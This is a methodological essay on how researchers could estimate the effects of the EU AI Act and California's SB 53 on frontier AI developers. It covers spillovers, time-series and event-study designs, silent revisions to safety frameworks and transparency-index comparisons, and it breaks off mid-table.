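If a law in one jurisdiction changes a model that serves the whole world, and this prevents a quarter of the failures both there and in the comparison jurisdiction, comparing the two gives an estimated effect of zero. The estimate would be the same if the law had done nothing.

The general case takes three quantities. Let *c* be the change that would have happened everywhere without the law, *t* the law's effect in the EU, and *s* the share of that effect that carries over to Brazil. Then:

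EU change = c + t

Brazil change = c + s × t

estimate = (c + t) − (c + s × t) = t(1 − s)

The common change *c* drops out, as it should, but so does the part of the law's effect that reached Brazil. If the law lowers failures by 10 points and 70% of the effect carries over, the estimate is only 3 points. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, derives the same kind of bias for policies whose effects cross borders, where the spillover is subtracted from the estimate. The bias can also exaggerate a law's effect. If a developer moved safety staff from its other products to its European one, *s* would be negative, and the comparison would count the decline in safety elsewhere as an improvement in Europe.

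Collecting more data doesn't solve this. With a million test questions, we could estimate t(1 − s) very precisely, but an estimate of 3 points fits both a 3-point effect that stayed in the EU and a 30-point effect of which 90% spread. Data from earlier years doesn't help either, because a single global model has the same failure rate in the EU and Brazil before the law. The parallel-trends check therefore passes perfectly, even though the comparison can't show how large the law's effect was.

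The same reasoning rules out a comparison of users in California and Nevada. SB 53's duties don't depend on where a developer's users live. A developer that tests its model more carefully because of SB 53 will release the same model in Reno as in Sacramento, and anyone in Nevada can read the framework on the developer's website.

Neighbouring places resemble each other, which helps comparison, but they are also the most exposed to spillovers. Butts revisits two studies of Empowerment Zones, a US programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One compared the zones with similar neighbourhoods, mostly far away, whose applications had failed, and found significant reductions in poverty. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Benefits that spread just beyond the zones' borders could explain the difference. Cao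 and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, re-examined a well-known evaluation of California's tobacco control programme and found evidence of spillovers. A state's rules for software that the whole country uses will almost certainly spill over too.

Adding another comparison group doesn't fix the design. A researcher could also measure something that the law doesn't target, such as errors in news summaries, and subtract the EU–Brazil difference in those errors from the EU–Brazil difference in harmful answers. This *triple difference* removes shocks that affect all AI products in the EU. But if the law reduced harmful answers equally in both places, both differences are zero, and so is the estimated effect, even though the law worked. *Three's a crowd* (2026) proposes a correction for spillovers in triple differences, but it works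 only if the spillover doesn't reach some of the comparison units. Butts's correction for ordinary difference-in-differences has the same requirement. No country with access to a model sold worldwide meets it.

### The GDPR and websites outside Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is the closest measured precedent. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before that date to six months after. They counted how many outside companies' servers each page contacted, for example to load adverts or measure traffic, and how many of those responded with a cookie, a small file that can identify a returning visitor. They sorted the sites by location and audience, because the GDPR applies to every combination except a non-EU site serving a non-EU audience.

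| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside servers contacted | Change in those sending cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU site, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU site, non-EU audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU site, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU site, non-EU audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Tracking also fell on websites that the law didn't cover, by 2.2 points, compared with 7.6 on the fully European ones. If the GDPR caused both falls, *s* is about 0.3 (2.2 ÷ 7.6), and a simple difference-in-differences would have found a fall of 5.4 points instead of 7.6. If something else reduced tracking everywhere by 2.2 points at the same time, 5.4 is correct and there was no spillover. The four numbers are consistent with both explanations.

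Peukert and colleagues acknowledged that the setting makes it hard to find a valid control group. They measured the break in each group's trend when the GDPR took effect, then looked for other events that might explain it. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal had become public two months earlier. Requests to Facebook's servers fell much more sharply right after the GDPR than after the scandal, so the scandal is unlikely to explain all of the drop.

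The size of the spillover also depended on when it was measured. The total number of outside servers soon resumed its upward trend in all four groups, and among the uncovered sites it ended up well above its earlier level. Cookies stayed lower on the covered sites but had returned to roughly their previous level on the uncovered sites by October 2018. A study that began several months after the date might have found a cleaner comparison group than one covering the first few weeks.

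The spillover is probably larger for AI, at least in how models behave. Website owners decide which outside services to use, so an owner in Brazil with no European visitors could ignore the GDPR, but a Brazilian who uses a global chatbot can't choose the version that would have existed without the EU's law. The organizations involved also differ in size, since most of the change in the GDPR study came from less popular websites, while the AI developers with the heaviest duties are a handful of very large companies.

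### Italy's block of ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over concerns about consent and privacy, and the ban lasted about a month. This was a rare case in which people in one country lost access to an AI system that their neighbours kept. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around censorship also rose in Italy.

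Kreitmeir and Raschky later reported different results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) uses daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. It reports that the ban briefly raised the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' output and lowered experienced programmers' productivity on routine tasks. Their two papers differ in sample and measure, and reading only one would give the wrong impression of how settled the effect is. Others have also studied the ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) applied a difference-in-differences design to all open-source developers on GitHub, and Savat (2023), in *A cautionary tale*, describes a study of firms' stock-market values that found the ban hurt businesses.

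These studies could use the method because access differed by country. Italy's ban was also sudden, so Italians had little chance to prepare for it, unlike developers facing the EU duties.

Studies of Italy's chatbot ban are little help in estimating the effect of safety rules, because they measure what happens to workers and firms when a chatbot disappears, while a safety law aims to change how the developer builds and tests it. Studies of blocked access also need to account for circumvention tools, because Italians who used them were not really treated. If a share *v* of the treated group evades a ban, and the ban affects only the people who don't evade it, the design recovers t(1 − v), where *t* is the average effect on those people. With a global model, the comparison group is also exposed to the changes a law causes, which likewise pushes the estimate towards zero.

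### What does differ by region

Comparisons between places can still work for things that developers or governments vary by place.

Access to a model can differ between jurisdictions if, for example, a developer releases it in the United States in March and in the EU in June, after further risk assessment. The length of the delay is itself an indicator, and a researcher could compare it for models above and below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, before and after August 2025. Privacy law, competition law or commercial plans can also delay a launch, so the result would need careful interpretation. During the delay, European and American users would have different models, so incidents per user could differ as a real effect of the law. Comparing behavioural scores, however, could wrongly suggest that the law made models less safe. If the older model that Europeans still use fails 40% of the time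 and the new one 30%, the EU law will appear to have raised failures by 10 percentage points.

Governments can also create differences in access. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, so researchers could compare how quickly American and foreign software teams fixed flaws while the block applied. As with Italy, this would estimate the effect of access to a model, not the effect of the AI Act or SB 53. The block was also based on citizenship, which is harder to observe than location.

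Developers can also vary settings by region, for example by running a stricter filter for accounts in the EU. Researchers can easily check for this by sending the same questions from accounts in several regions on the same day. A consistent difference would make a regional comparison of behaviour worthwhile. If the answers match, researchers should expect that comparison to give an estimate near zero whatever the law did, and should use another design. Many providers' terms of service restrict benchmarking, which may make the check difficult.

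Legal filings differ most clearly between jurisdictions. The AI Office receives notifications and incident reports that nobody sends to Brazil, so Brazil has no filings to compare them with. The EU and California can be compared, with some caution. CSIS lists serious cybersecurity breaches, serious harm to property and violations of fundamental rights among the EU's serious incidents, all without SB 53's catastrophic thresholds. An event like the Hugging Face intrusion might therefore count in Brussels and not in Sacramento. Reporting deadlines under the Code run from two days for disrupted critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health or property. Since largely the same companies report to both regulators, a gap between the two totals would mostly reflect the definitions, which would help researchers estimate how many incidents the Californian total misses. For this, both regulators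 would have to release their counts by developer or by type of event.

| What varies by place | Example | Indicators it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Italy, 2023; the US directive of June 2026 | Incidents and misuse per user; launch delays |
| Settings | A stricter filter for EU accounts (hypothetical) | Behavioural test scores, measured from each region |
| Filings | Incident reports to the AI Office and to California | The effect of each definition on incident counts |

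### Worldwide adoption as an effect of the law

Defenders of the EU's approach reasonably argue that if a European law makes a model safer in Brazil, that change is part of the law's effect, and subtracting it from the estimate is a mistake. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the EU's power to set rules beyond its borders, and Peukert and colleagues set out to test for one.

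Whether the subtraction is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants to know. For a European legislator who asks how much safer the law made Europeans, the answer is *t*. For someone interested in everybody who uses the model, it is the average effect over all users:

worldwide effect = t × (w + s(1 − w))

Here *w* is the EU's share of users. Suppose it is 15% and *t* is a 10-point fall in failures. If the effect stays in Europe, failures fall by 1.5 points worldwide, and the difference-in-differences estimate is a 10-point fall, which is correct for Europe. If the whole effect spreads to other countries, failures fall by 10 points worldwide, but the estimate is zero. The estimate shrinks as more of the effect spreads, even though the worldwide benefit grows.

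Similar practices around the world don't prove that the EU caused them. CSIS argues that frontier AI rules converged through "coevolution" and probably not through a Brussels effect. President Biden's 2023 executive order was the first internationally influential document in the field, and most US state bills still refer to its computing threshold. The same companies and many of the same experts then helped shape several sets of rules. Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Safety frameworks and risk assessments might have spread worldwide without the AI Act.

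A researcher can make progress by studying practices that only one law calls for. According to CSIS, the EU's Code covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, but US state laws don't. Suppose that, of ten frameworks that developers publish for worldwide use, two covered manipulation in mid-2025 and six did by the end of 2026, while the number covering a comparable risk that no law mentions rose from two to three. The estimated effect of the Code is then (6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3 more frameworks covering manipulation.

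This is still a difference-in-differences, but it compares topics instead of places, so worldwide adoption counts towards the law's effect. The parallel trends assumption is that, without the Code, interest in the two risks would have grown equally. This could easily fail if, for example, new models became much more persuasive in 2026. Spillovers are again possible, because a company that writes a chapter on manipulation for EU regulators may add other topics at the same time. With only ten frameworks, one company's decision would also shift the estimate noticeably. The design can detect only the effects of what is distinctive about the EU's rules. If the AI Act's main effect were to make every developer do the risk assessments that California also requires, comparing topics would miss it, and the researcher would have to rely on the dates or on differences between developers.

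## Before-and-after comparisons around the EU and California dates

Even when every country gets the same model, a researcher can compare developers with their own past. The earlier trend serves as the counterfactual, and the researcher tests whether the indicator departed from it when the law began. This works best when a law starts on one known day and changes behavior quickly, with many measurements before and after that day. The EU duties and SB 53 are a poor fit because they began five months apart, developers knew about both in advance, and most indicators have only a few measurements.

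### Breaks in level and slope

Statisticians call this design an *interrupted time series*. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the standard model. With time after the law counted from its start, it is:

Y = b0 + b1 × T + b2 × X + b3 × X × (T − T0)

*Y* is the indicator at time *T*. The law begins at *T0*, and *X* is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. *b0* is the indicator's starting value, and *b1* is its trend before the law. *b2* is the break in level, a sudden jump when the law begins, and *b3* is the break in slope, a change in how fast the indicator grows.

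Suppose a researcher counts the safety items that a group of developers publish each quarter. The count starts at 20 and rises by one a quarter. A law begins in quarter 8, adds three items at once, and adds another half an item in each quarter after that. In quarter 12:

with the law: 20 + 12 + 3 + (0.5 × 4) = 37

without the law: 20 + 12 = 32

The law's effect by then is five items, and its average effect over quarters 8 to 12 is four. Subtracting the average before the law (23.5) from the average for those quarters (34) gives 10.5 items, because the difference also includes 6.5 items from the trend that was already there.

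Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They used 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute heart problems, with 600 to 1,100 cases a month. Because the risk from passive smoking fades quickly, they modelled an immediate change in the level of admissions and no change in slope. They found that admissions fell by 11%. Even this clean case had a possible confounder, because hospitals had been adopting a new test for heart damage since 2000, which may have changed how many cases they counted.

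Researchers should decide whether to expect a jump, a change in slope or a delayed effect before they look at the outcome. If they try several and keep the one that fits best, they will often mistake random noise for an effect. For SB 53, a jump in published documents is a reasonable guess, because the duty to publish starts on a fixed date. A change in slope seems more likely for the EU duties, because pressure from the AI Office probably built up over the first year. Model behaviour would probably respond to either law with a delay, because developers have to train or adjust a model before anyone can test it.

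### How many readings a break needs

Lopez Bernal and colleagues give no fixed minimum number of readings, because it depends on how noisy the series is, how large the effect is and how evenly the readings are split before and after the date. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, reports that other researchers have suggested minimums of three or eight readings on each side, then simulates 10,000 series per scenario to test what series of different lengths can detect.

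Simulated series with ten readings in total gave unreliable results. With 20 readings, half before the change and half after, and an autocorrelation of 0.5 (meaning that each reading's random error partly carries over to the next), a jump had to be at least 30%, or a trend change at least 50%, to have an 80% chance of showing up as significant. With 50 readings, these minimums fell to 25% and 15%. The series started at 10 and had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, so a noisier indicator would need a larger effect to have the same chance of detection.

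Other simulations have produced more favorable results. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* concludes that the method can work with few time points, but becomes difficult when there are several interventions or the trend isn't a straight line. AI safety indicators are likely to have both problems.

Twenty quarterly readings centred on 1 January 2026 would run from July 2023 to June 2028. The document list in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) dates Anthropic's first safety framework to September 2023 and those of most other developers to 2024 or 2025. Most of the early readings would therefore be empty, and the late ones would overlap with the New York and Illinois laws. Monthly readings would accumulate faster, but a framework that changes once a year gives the same reading for twelve months, and the repeated readings add almost no information.

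A short time series that shows no break is weak evidence that a law had no effect. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* makes the same point about health policy, where few published studies calculate in advance how large an effect they could detect.

### Event studies

An *event study* estimates a separate effect for each period before and after the law, so the researcher doesn't have to assume a shape. A common version is:

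Y(i, t) = a(i) + c(t) + m(k)

Here *a(i)* is developer *i*'s own baseline and *c(t)* is a shift that affects every developer in period *t*. *m(k)* is the effect on a developer whose law began *k* periods ago, and it is zero for developers without a law. Negative values of *k* are periods before the law. Researchers usually set *m* to zero for the last period before the law and plot the estimates for the other periods. If the estimates are close to zero before the law but not after it, the plot is consistent with an effect of the law.

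Another check is to assign the law a false, earlier start date and see whether an "effect" appears. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) describes this placebo test as one of the existing ways to test for parallel trends. The test would be hard to interpret for SB 53, because a false start date in July 2025 would pick up any effect of the EU duties that began in August.

An event study can work with fewer periods than an interrupted time series, but it needs enough developers in each period, including some that no law covers or whose law took effect on a different date. SB 53 took effect on the same day for every large frontier developer, so one quarter after SB 53 is the second quarter of 2026 for all of them. Without developers that the law doesn't cover, the model can't separate the law's effect after *k* quarters, *m(k)*, from changes that affect all developers in calendar quarter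 *t*, *c(t)*. Only twelve developers have published frameworks, which is a small sample for this method.

### Choosing the start date

Both designs need a start date, and each law offers several. For the EU Act, the start date could be August 2024, when the Act entered into force; August 2025, when the duties applied; or August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. For SB 53, it could be September 2025, when Newsom signed the law, or January 2026, when it took effect. A researcher could also use the earlier date when legislators proposed each law, but proposals often fail. For example, developers may have prepared for SB 1047 in 2024 before Newsom vetoed it.

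Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, separate the decision to adopt a policy from its implementation. Their example is the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Insurers in Pennsylvania seem to have changed their premiums after the state applied to expand the programme but before the federal government approved it. The decision and the implementation can each have an effect, and researchers should choose which to estimate. To compare against a world in which the law was never passed, they should estimate the effect of the decision and set the start date no later than the signing.

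A late start date creates a problem called *anticipation*, where people respond to a law before it begins. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, shows how this changes a difference-in-differences estimate:

true effect = estimate + anticipation effect − difference in trends

The anticipation effect is how much the law had already changed the indicator in the last period before it took effect. Suppose developers published three extra items in late 2025 because they expected SB 53, and two more after 1 January. If their trends would otherwise have matched the comparison group's, a researcher who uses December as the baseline will find an effect of two items, while the true effect is five.

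Anticipation can also make an effect look too large. Fenaroli notes that people may have put off buying medicines until Medicare Part D began covering prescription drugs for older Americans. The AI equivalent would be a developer that held back a safety report in late 2025 so it could publish it in the form SB 53 requires. If that lowered the December count by one item, and the estimate is again two, the true effect is 2 − 1 = 1.

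If the developers covered by the law published two more items than others during 2025, they may have been preparing for the law, or their output may have been growing faster anyway. Data from earlier periods can't settle which. Fenaroli shows that the data are compatible with any effect unless both explanations are limited in size, and proposes setting plausible ranges for anticipation and for the difference in trends, then finding how large each would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Where a policy has a clear gap between announcement and start, the change during that gap helps to set the range for anticipation. For SB 53 the gap was three months, and it came just after the EU duties began.

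One simpler remedy, suggested in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), is to move a policy's start date back to when the government announced it. Another, more usual one, described in *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021), is to drop the data from just before the start. For SB 53, that would mean dropping October to December 2025. By Zhu's dates, Anthropic first issued a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI released a new version of its safety framework on 30 December. A start date of 1 January would count both as unaffected by the law, and dropping the quarter would ignore them. Moving the start back to the signing is probably the best of the three choices, because it would count them as possible responses to SB 53.

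### Two laws five months apart

Using an earlier start date makes it harder to separate the effects of the two laws, because Newsom signed SB 53 only eight weeks after the EU duties began. If a company under both laws changed its practice in October 2025, a researcher couldn't tell from the timing alone whether it was complying with the EU duties or preparing for SB 53.

Opioid researchers also have to separate the effects of laws adopted close together. In *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) used 18 years of death rates from all 50 US states to simulate states adopting two opioid policies at different intervals. Leaving one policy out of the model biased the estimate for the other by more than 85%, so a law that cut deaths by 10 could appear to cut them by more than 18. The bias was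 worst when the policies came in quick succession. Including both policies removed the bias, but the estimates were imprecise when the dates were close together. Of 145 earlier opioid studies the team had reviewed, 65% controlled for no other policy.

Griffin and colleagues had states without either policy to compare with. With developers that are under both laws, a researcher would have to fit one break for the EU and another for California:

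Y = b0 + b1 × T + b2 × X(EU) + b3 × X(California)

Only the readings from August to December 2025 show the EU's effect separately from SB 53's. Suppose there is no underlying trend, SB 53 does nothing, and the EU duties add two items by the autumn of 2025 and six by the spring of 2026. The model would attribute two items to the EU and four to SB 53. To avoid this error, a researcher would have to know how quickly the EU duties produce their effects.

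Those five months contain almost no data on safety frameworks. In Zhu's list, only Google DeepMind and xAI released new numbered or dated versions in that time. Google DeepMind's came out on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the EU duties began and a week before Newsom signed SB 53.

### Measuring silent changes to safety frameworks

Zhu's study, from the Oxford Internet Institute, comes closest so far to a repeated measure that spans the dates of both laws. It covers all 43 public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks that Zhu could retrieve, including files that developers replaced without a new version number. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and classed each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added.

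A change is *material* if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength isn't. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about it. A change is *announced* if the account identifies it and its direction, *partially announced* if the account names the commitment or its general type but not what happened to it, and *silent* if the account names neither the commitment nor its type.

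The *silent revision rate* has two versions:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft only partially announced a change in its 2026 framework. It had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but didn't say that the reviews became less frequent. Anthropic made a silent change in version 3.0 of its framework, dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It didn't mention this in its account of the revision.

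Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revision, and these eight pairs contained 392 material changes. On the strict reading, which counts the 134 vaguely announced changes as silent, 252 changes (64%) were silent. On the lenient reading, which does not, 118 (30%) were. Counting sections of the document instead of individual commitments lowers the rates to 49% and 20%.

Zhu also found that 75% of traced changes (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This excludes 173 newly added commitments; counting them all as strengthenings would lower the share to 48% (230 of 479). Zhu's rules class changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakened, and leaving these out would lower the 75% to 70%. Developers seem to have described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings but left them out of announcements about as often. On the strict reading, 70%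 of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model made the first pass through the documents. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and checked a sample of the rest. Three more runs of the same model then recoded every row. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where at least one run disagreed, and new instances of the model coded those rows again without seeing the earlier codes. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50 rows.

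Those two models agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material and on their direction, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 or higher (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). On whether a developer had announced a change, they scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether to code a change as announced or partially announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one.

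The lenient rate's weakness is that it depended heavily on where Zhu drew the line between a vague announcement and no announcement. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result, and was the only human who coded the changes. Zhu calls the lack of an independent human coder the study's most consequential limitation. The other coders were all language models made by Anthropic, which also wrote the frameworks in two of the eight pairs. These models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people would be. Zhu has released the coding materials so that others can repeat the work.

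### The split at 1 January 2026

Zhu divides the eight pairs by whether the newer version came out before or after SB 53 took effect. Zhu's published counts also allow other splits of the same data, all on the strict reading:

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's split at 1 January 2026 | 92 of 153 (60%), three pairs | 160 of 239 (67%), five pairs |
| The same, without Naver | 92 of 153 (60%), three pairs | 143 of 215 (67%), four pairs |
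| Split at 2 August 2025 | 68 of 121 (56%), two pairs | 184 of 271 (68%), six pairs |
| Split at 1 January 2026, with xAI's unexplained changes counted as silent | 136 of 197 (69%), six pairs | 204 of 283 (72%), six pairs |
| Anthropic only, at 1 January 2026 | 44 of 79 (56%), one pair | 58 of 86 (67%), one pair |
| Google DeepMind only, at 1 January 2026 | 24 of 32 (75%), one pair | 13 of 27 (48%), one pair |

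The silent share rose by seven points after SB 53 took effect. The pair of framework versions from Naver, a South Korean company, is doubtful because the 2024 version is public only as an English summary, which makes too many later commitments look new. Leaving that pair out barely changes the result. Splitting the pairs at the start of the EU duties instead gives an increase of 12 points, but only because Google DeepMind's September 2025 version moves from the "before" group to the "after" group.

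xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no silent revision rate. The latest, from 30 June 2026, contains 44 material changes by Zhu's count. SB 53 had by then required developers to publish a justification for material changes for six months. The statute doesn't define a material change, so the missing account doesn't establish a violation. It does mean that Zhu's rate leaves out the developer that explained the least, and counting its changes as silent shrinks the increase to three points.

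The developers also differ before and after January 2026. OpenAI appears only in the earlier period, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Their rates of silent changes moved in opposite directions, and their combined rate barely changed, from 61% (68 of 111) to 63% (71 of 113).

Anthropic also went from an itemised changelog to a long blog post, while Google DeepMind went from a blog post to an itemised changelog. In both cases, the silent rate was lower for the itemised account. This is consistent with developers disclosing more in lists than in prose, although Zhu found that the gap between the two forms across all eight pairs (61% and 70%) could be due to chance. SB 53 may have influenced the choice of form, but it requires only a justification, so a developer could comply with either.

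Anthropic's increase could also come from Zhu's omission of four smaller 2026 revisions for which Anthropic published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu assigns these a silent rate of zero and leaves them out of the split. The one Zhu traced had five material changes, all marked. If the other three also had five each, Anthropic's silent rate for 2026 would be 58 of 106, or 55%, almost the same as the 56% before. Anthropic published its first redline in May 2025, before either law's duties began, so the practice may not be a response to either law.

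The 392 changes count as only eight observations, because all the changes in one revision depend on how one company wrote one account. Shuffling the before and after labels gives a rough idea of how large an increase chance could produce. There are 56 ways to divide the eight pairs into groups of three and five, and in 16 of them (29%) the average rate rises by at least as much as in the real split. An increase of this size would therefore not be unusual even if the date had no effect.

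An interrupted time series can't help either, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have only one rate before January 2026 and one after it. That leaves no earlier trend to extend and no way to tell how much a company's rate normally varies between revisions. The eight rates range from 48% to 86%, which suggests that it could vary a lot. Zhu says that so few pairs can't support a causal claim, and that silence did not fall when the duty to justify changes took effect. The second point is accurate as a description, but without the law silence could have fallen, stayed level or risen further.

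### A series that could show an effect

A useful silent revision rate would cover every revision, including redlined ones and those with no account of the changes, and the people coding them wouldn't know the dates. It would also need a comparison series, which Zhu's collection lacks. Developers' privacy policies might work, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to justify changes to them. If silent changes became rarer in safety frameworks after January 2026 but not in privacy policies, SB 53 would be a more likely explanation than a general move towards openness.

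Companies revise their safety frameworks too rarely for a good time series. They release models more often, and each release can be measured, for example by the number of risk assessments in its transparency report, the role of outside evaluators or its score on a fixed set of tests. If eight developers each released four models a year, there would be 32 measurements a year, although those from the same developer would tend to resemble each other. About 13 would fall in the five months between the start of the EU duties and the start of SB 53, a window in which only one framework revision now has a silent rate. Thirteen measurements might be enough to detect a large and immediate effect of the EU duties. If the effect built up over a year, part of it would still appear to come from SB 53.

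## Comparing developers that the laws treat differently

Comparing developers over the same months removes changes that affected all of them, but it requires some developers that a law leaves alone, or at least binds less tightly. The EU and California rules divide developers in three ways that might serve:

| Comparison | What differs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories and non-signatories of the EU's Code | How a provider shows that it complies with the AI Act | Firms choose whether to sign |
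| Firms or models above and below a threshold | The EU's systemic-risk duties (10^25 operations); SB 53's heavier duties (10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue) | Few firms are near a threshold, and most keep their computing figures secret |
| US and Chinese firms | SB 53's heavier duties probably bind the large US firms and not the Chinese ones | Chinese firms have rules of their own |

None of the comparison groups is untreated. Meta hasn't signed the Code, but the AI Act applies to it as much as to Google. Comparing signatories with non-signatories therefore estimates the added effect of signing once the Act is in force, not the effect of the Act itself. If the Act led every provider to publish a summary of its training data, this comparison would put that effect at zero.

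### Why signatories differ from other firms

Firms that already publish most of what the Code asks for give up little by signing, so they are likelier to sign. Economists call this *selection*. Suppose that the firms willing to sign would average 50 points out of 100 on a disclosure score without any Code, that the unwilling ones would average 40, and that signing adds two points:

gap = 52 − 40 = 12 = 2 (effect of signing) + 10 (selection)

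A difference-in-differences design removes the ten points if the same gap existed the year before. The estimate is still biased if the willing firms were also improving faster. If they would have gained four points over the year without the Code and the others none, the estimate is six points when the true effect is two. This seems a real danger, because a promise to publish more is easiest for a firm that already plans to. Selection could also work in the other direction, since a firm with a reputation for secrecy might sign to repair it.

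### Signatories in the transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has the best public data for this comparison. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, such as the size of their training data or the names of outside parties who tested a model before release. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

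The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but much of that fall may not reflect a loss of transparency. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, nine were unchanged and 55 were new. The team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones, often with a stricter standard. Four of the 13 companies had never been in the index before. Fourteen companies wrote their own reports for the 2024 edition, but seven did so in 2025, when the index team compiled the other six from public sources. The team's reports averaged 25 points and the companies' own reports 54, partly because a company can disclose new information in its report. Still, seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025.

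By the end of 2025, according to Wan and colleagues, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed part of it. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed. If xAI counts as a signatory, the signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average. The published scores allow other versions of the same comparison:

| 2025 scores | Signatories | Non-signatories | Gap |
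|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 firms, with xAI as a signatory | 45.0 | 33.8 | 11.2 |
| All 13 firms, with xAI as a non-signatory | 49.4 | 30.5 | 18.9 |
| Without IBM | 37.9 | 33.8 | 4.1 |
| Only firms that sell mainly to businesses | 68.7 | 66.0 | 2.7 |
| Only the other firms | 30.8 | 25.8 | 5.0 |
| Only the nine firms also scored in 2024 | 49.4 | 48.5 | 0.9 |

Most of the gap depends on IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Firms that sell mainly to other businesses also score much higher, probably because their customers ask for this information, and three of the four such firms in the index signed the Code. Comparing firms with the same type of customer cuts the gap by more than half.

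The Code can hardly have caused even the remaining gap. The index covers each company's main model as of May 2025, and the reports date from May and June, before the EU published the Code on 10 July. Companies could respond to their draft scores in August and September, and their responses raised the scores by 9.7 points on average, so the Code could have had some effect then. But Wan and colleagues believe that the EU policy "currently has minimal impact on corporate transparency." Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leads, helped write the Code as an independent expert, so he had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

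*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* predicts that the EU AI Act will raise scores in later editions, mainly through the public summary of training data, and its data indicators were written to match the EU's template for that summary. Comparing signatories of the EU's code of practice with non-signatories would largely miss this effect, because both must publish the summary. It would be better to compare the data indicators with indicators that no EU rule covers, but that has to wait for a new edition. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as the latest.

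### A difference-in-differences on the two editions

The changes between 2024 and 2025 can still show how the method works with so few firms. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Meta is the only one of the six that didn't sign.

signatories' average change = (−2 − 5 − 6 − 14 − 37) ÷ 5 = −12.8

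estimate = −12.8 − (−29) = +16.2

Leaving out Mistral, which had the largest fall, raises the estimate to +22.3. A reader might take either figure as evidence that signing protected transparency while standards declined elsewhere.

However, a list of companies whose scores fell is a poor sample, because it leaves out signatories whose scores rose. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. AI21 Labs also belongs in the comparison as a second non-signatory. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, puts its fall at less than ten points, so its 2024 score was between 67 and 75. These are all nine firms with scores in both years:

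| Firm | Signed the Code? | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
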